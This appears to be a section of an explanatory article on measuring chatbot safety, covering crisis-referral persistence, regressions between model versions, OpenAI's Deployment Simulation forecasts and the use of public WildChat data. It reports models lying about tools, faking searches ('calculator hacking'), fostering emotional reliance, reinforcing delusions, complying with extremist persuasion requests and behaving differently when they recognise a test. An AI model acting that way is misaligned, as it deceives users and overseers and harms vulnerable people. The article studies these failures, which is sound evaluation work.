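*What do AI chatbots do after users decline therapeutic redirection* (Nepal, Heo and colleagues, 2026) provides the clearest sign of a narrow improvement. In September 2026, the researchers ran 2,550 scripted conversations with 17 chatbots from eight companies. Each began with the user mentioning suicidal thoughts. The user declined outside help whenever the chatbot suggested it, up to ten times, and then changed the subject to medieval history.

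All 17 chatbots offered help in every conversation, and in 99.7% of conversations they did so in the first reply, so they would all pass a test that checked only for an offer of help. But they differed widely in how long they kept recommending outside help after it was refused. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 continued through an average of 0.01 refusals, which means it almost always stopped at the first one, while Google's Gemini 3.7 Flash continued through an average of 9.94.

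The researchers could compare consecutive versions of five chatbots, and the newer version gave up sooner in all five. The number of refusals fell most in two OpenAI models, by about half.

A chatbot that stops repeating a referral sooner isn't clearly worse. Gemini 3.7 Flash kept repeating its referral but rarely asked whether the user was safe once the subject had changed. The Claude models asked about safety in nearly every reply after a user refused a referral, but rarely mentioned outside help again. Nepal and colleagues acknowledge that nobody knows how persistent a chatbot should be.

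A better reply might ask why the person doesn't want to call, because cost, fear of the police and a bad experience with a helpline all need different answers. But only 2% of the 8,818 replies that urged users to seek help asked what was stopping them. The chatbots have learned to make referrals, which developers test and California's law on companion chatbots requires, but they have learned much less about getting people to accept them.

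#### From one model to the next

A company can also fix a problem in one model and release another that has it. *It's the Thought that Counts* (2025) tested whether chatbots would try to persuade someone of harmful ideas. The paper reports that after the researchers showed an early version of their results to Google, OpenAI and Anthropic, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro made far fewer attempts on the plainly harmful topics.

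*Revisiting Frontier LLMs' Attempts to Persuade on Extreme Topics* (Kowal, Timm and colleagues, 2026) tested whether newer models would comply with requests for persuasion on subjects such as radicalisation and child sexual abuse. OpenAI's and Anthropic's models almost never complied, while Google's Gemini 3 Pro complied with almost any request, even without a jailbreak.

Google may have corrected Gemini 2.5 Pro with a filter or a late round of training that it didn't repeat for Gemini 3 Pro. Whatever the cause, Google could have caught the problem by keeping a test for every past failure and running all of them on each new model, a routine practice in software engineering.

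#### Languages, apps and APIs

Steel, Owen and Bridgman (2026), in *Online Harms AI Audit*, tried to get four companies' chatbots to produce harmful content in English and French. For most systems, the language made little difference. The main exception was a Gemini model that resisted better in French than in English, so a developer can't assume that English is always the safest language. Both languages are widely spoken, so the result may not hold for languages with much less training data.

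The audit also compared the public apps with the APIs that researchers usually test. ChatGPT's app did better than its API, but the app often ran a different model, so Steel and colleagues couldn't tell whether extra safeguards or the model itself caused the difference.

*LLM Spirals of Delusion* found differences in behaviour even between versions that OpenAI presents as equivalent. GPT-4o suggested outside help 40 times as often in the app as through the API, and showed about half as much harmful behaviour. GPT-5 did better through the API than in the app. Nepal and colleagues used APIs without a system prompt, so the chatbots they tested might be more or less persistent in the apps.

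Results can also go out of date quickly. *LLM Spirals of Delusion* tested GPT-5 through the API in early October 2025 and found much more helpful behaviour than harmful behaviour. A mid-August test with the same opening messages had found about ten times as much harmful behaviour as helpful behaviour. The model's name in the API hadn't changed. The retrained GPT-5 of 3 October may explain the difference. If so, the model improved, but a company could also make a model worse without changing its name.

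All these studies score replies, but measuring whether fewer people come to harm requires data on people. *Characterizing Artificial Intelligence Psychosis in a Large Medical Setting* used health records from a large US medical provider. It found interactions with chatbots that had worsened psychosis, most often in patients having their first episode. Many of the cases followed the release of GPT-4o, but the study can't show that GPT-4o caused them. Doctors had recorded such cases for only 0.013% of patients with a psychosis diagnosis, or about 1 in 7,700, so showing whether a fix had reduced them would require records from many hospitals.

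### Testing a new model on old conversations

OpenAI's usual safety tests concentrate on hard cases, so they don't reveal how often a model will go wrong in ordinary use. In June 2026, OpenAI described a method for forecasting that, which it calls Deployment Simulation. It has five steps:

1. Sample. Software picks random points in recent conversations with the current model, removes identifying details and keeps everything up to the user's latest message.
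2. Regenerate. The new, unreleased model writes the next reply.
3. Audit. A language model searches the new replies for kinds of misbehaviour that nobody has named yet.
4. Estimate. Automated graders count the bad replies in each known category. The share becomes the forecast for the new model.
5. Check. After the release, the same graders examine real conversations with the new model, and the researchers compare the results with the forecast.

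The last step is unusual because it can prove the developer wrong. If a company reports only that a new model scored 92% on an internal test, no later event can contradict that report.

The method also makes it harder for a model to tell that it is being tested. This matters because a fix can seem broader than it is if the model behaves better when it recognises a test. OpenAI had GPT-5.2 judge whether conversations came from real use or from an evaluation. It labelled 5.4% of real conversations and 5.1% of simulated ones as evaluations, compared with almost 100% for a set of conventional tests of coding, mathematics and misbehaviour.

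#### How good were the forecasts?

Williams and colleagues tried the method on about 1.3 million conversations, with 20 categories of bad behaviour, from encouraging self-harm to lying about tools. They compared the forecasts with OpenAI's usual tests, which use challenging prompts that caused trouble in the past.

The researchers first looked at cases where the real rate had changed by a factor of at least 1.5 between one model and the next. The simulation correctly predicted whether the rate would rise or fall in 12 of 13 cases (92%), while the challenging prompts were right in 7 (54%). Three of the challenging prompts' six misses concerned extremism, where no model had failed any of the prompts, so the test predicted no change. The gap narrowed when the researchers included smaller changes, with the simulation right in 20 of 27 cases and the challenging prompts in 16.

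The forecasts were typically off by a factor of about 1.5, so a true rate of 10 in 100,000 might be forecast as 15 or 7. For GPT-5.4, the simulation was no more accurate overall than assuming that every rate would stay the same as with GPT-5.2. It was more accurate for 8 of the 11 categories whose rates changed a lot, but less accurate for most of the others. A developer mainly wants warning of large changes, so the simulation may still be worth using.

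The table gives six of the 20 categories, in bad replies per 100,000.

| Category | GPT-5.2, actual | GPT-5.4, forecast | GPT-5.4, actual |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lying about tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Help with violent wrongdoing | 25.0 | 15.9 | 15.9 |
| Self-harm | 5.1 | 5.5 | 3.7 |
| Reinforcing delusions, mania or paranoia | 3.5 | 3.1 | 5.2 |
| Encouraging emotional reliance | 12.6 | 10.6 | 32.1 |
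| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

The forecast for lying about tools was very accurate, and OpenAI would have known from it that the problem was about to triple. The forecast for calculator hacking, the fake searches first seen in GPT-5.1, was too low by a factor of 21.

The forecast error for emotional reliance is more worrying for anyone concerned about vulnerable users. The simulation predicted a rate slightly below the old model's, so staff who relied on it would have had no reason to look closer. The actual rate rose to two and a half times the old model's.

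Most of the largest errors happened because the simulation didn't reproduce ChatGPT exactly, for example in how its tools responded. The researchers estimated that with a perfect simulation, the largest error would have been about 2.5-fold. They have since corrected what they think was the main mismatch, but the published forecasts don't show how much that helps.

The team publicly registered its GPT-5.4 forecasts before the model came out, then revised them after the release but before anyone had looked at the results. It later found a mistake that had made the challenging prompts seem less accurate than they were. After the correction, the simulation won in six of nine categories instead of eight, and the researchers no longer treat that comparison as confirmed. Few companies publish enough about their safety tests for outsiders to learn of a mistake like this.

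The new model writes only one reply in the simulation, after a history that the old model helped to create. The simulation could therefore show whether the new model would tell the man to keep taking his tablets at message 140, but not whether its earlier replies would have flattered him into asking. *DelusionEval* has the same limitation. OpenAI simulated several turns in early experiments and saw no meaningful improvement in its estimates, but those estimates covered all kinds of traffic, and most conversations aren't spirals.

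The study also covered only OpenAI's Thinking models, which reason before they reply. Instant models, such as those OpenAI made less preachy in 2026, might behave differently.

### Why rare harms need their own tests

A random sample contains few of the conversations that matter most. At GPT-5.4's rate of 5.2 in 100,000, a sample of 200,000 replies would include about 10 that reinforced a delusion. If a fix halved the rate, the next sample would have about 5. But chance commonly moves a count of 10 up or down by 3, so the developer couldn't be confident that the fix had worked. If one delusion in a hundred involved number plates, the sample would probably contain none of those.

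In a targeted test, every conversation is about number plates. That test would show at once that the new model in the invented example still fails in 34 of 50 replies. But it wouldn't reveal how many people are affected. For that, the developer has to combine the two kinds of evidence:

harmful replies per million = how often the situation arises per million × share of replies that go wrong

Suppose the situation arises in 2 of every million messages. If the chatbot fails in 68% of those cases, a billion messages would produce about 1,360 harmful replies. A broader fix that cut the failure rate to 10% would reduce that to 200. Williams and colleagues suggest a more formal version of this estimate, in which the developer samples risky conversations more heavily and then corrects for the oversampling.

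Some failures, such as giving useful help with a biological weapon, are too dangerous to measure by counting real cases. A developer has to hire experts to provoke them before release. The experts have to keep changing their approach, because altered jailbreaks got past updated classifiers more often than unaltered ones. OpenAI presents its simulation as a supplement to this work. Even a very large sample of old conversations can't include requests that people will make only once a new model can help with them.

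### Can outsiders use public conversations instead?

Only OpenAI can replay private ChatGPT conversations. In *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, OpenAI researchers Sheahan and Carroll (2026) tested WildChat, a substitute that anyone can download. It contains a million conversations from 2023 and 2024, whose users got free access to ChatGPT's models in return for agreeing to publication. The researchers had five of OpenAI's newer models write a new final reply to about 100,000 of these conversations, then compared the rates of bad behaviour with those in real traffic.

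For three of the models, estimates from the old conversations were within a factor of about three of the real rates on average. The conversations even revealed GPT-5.1's calculator hacking at close to its true rate, although no model had that habit when people wrote the messages. In the companion study by Williams and colleagues, WildChat correctly predicted 64% of the time which of two models would do better. That is better than chance, but not accurate enough to settle whether a particular fix has worked.

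Public data also allows comparisons between companies, which can't share private chats with one another. Sheahan and Carroll ran 10,000 WildChat prompts through 15 models from four companies and had GPT-5.4 judge the replies. Their ranking almost matched one from Petri, an Anthropic tool that probes models with invented scenarios, for the 11 models that appeared in both tests. The researchers acknowledge that GPT-5.4, an OpenAI model, may be lenient towards other OpenAI models. Repeating the test with another OpenAI model as judge hardly changed the ranking, but both judges may share the same bias.

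WildChat is much less useful for behaviour that involves tools, where the errors were about 37 times as large. It is also a poor source of conversations like the one about the street lamp. About two-thirds of the sampled conversations had at most two user messages, and 3% contained only a greeting.

Outsiders who want to test long conversations must therefore simulate them or ask people to donate their chats. Donated chats are realistic but full of names, places and family quarrels. Moore and colleagues had eight people check the short extracts by hand for identifying details. The team couldn't check the longer histories reliably, so it has kept those private, even though the models had behaved worse in them.
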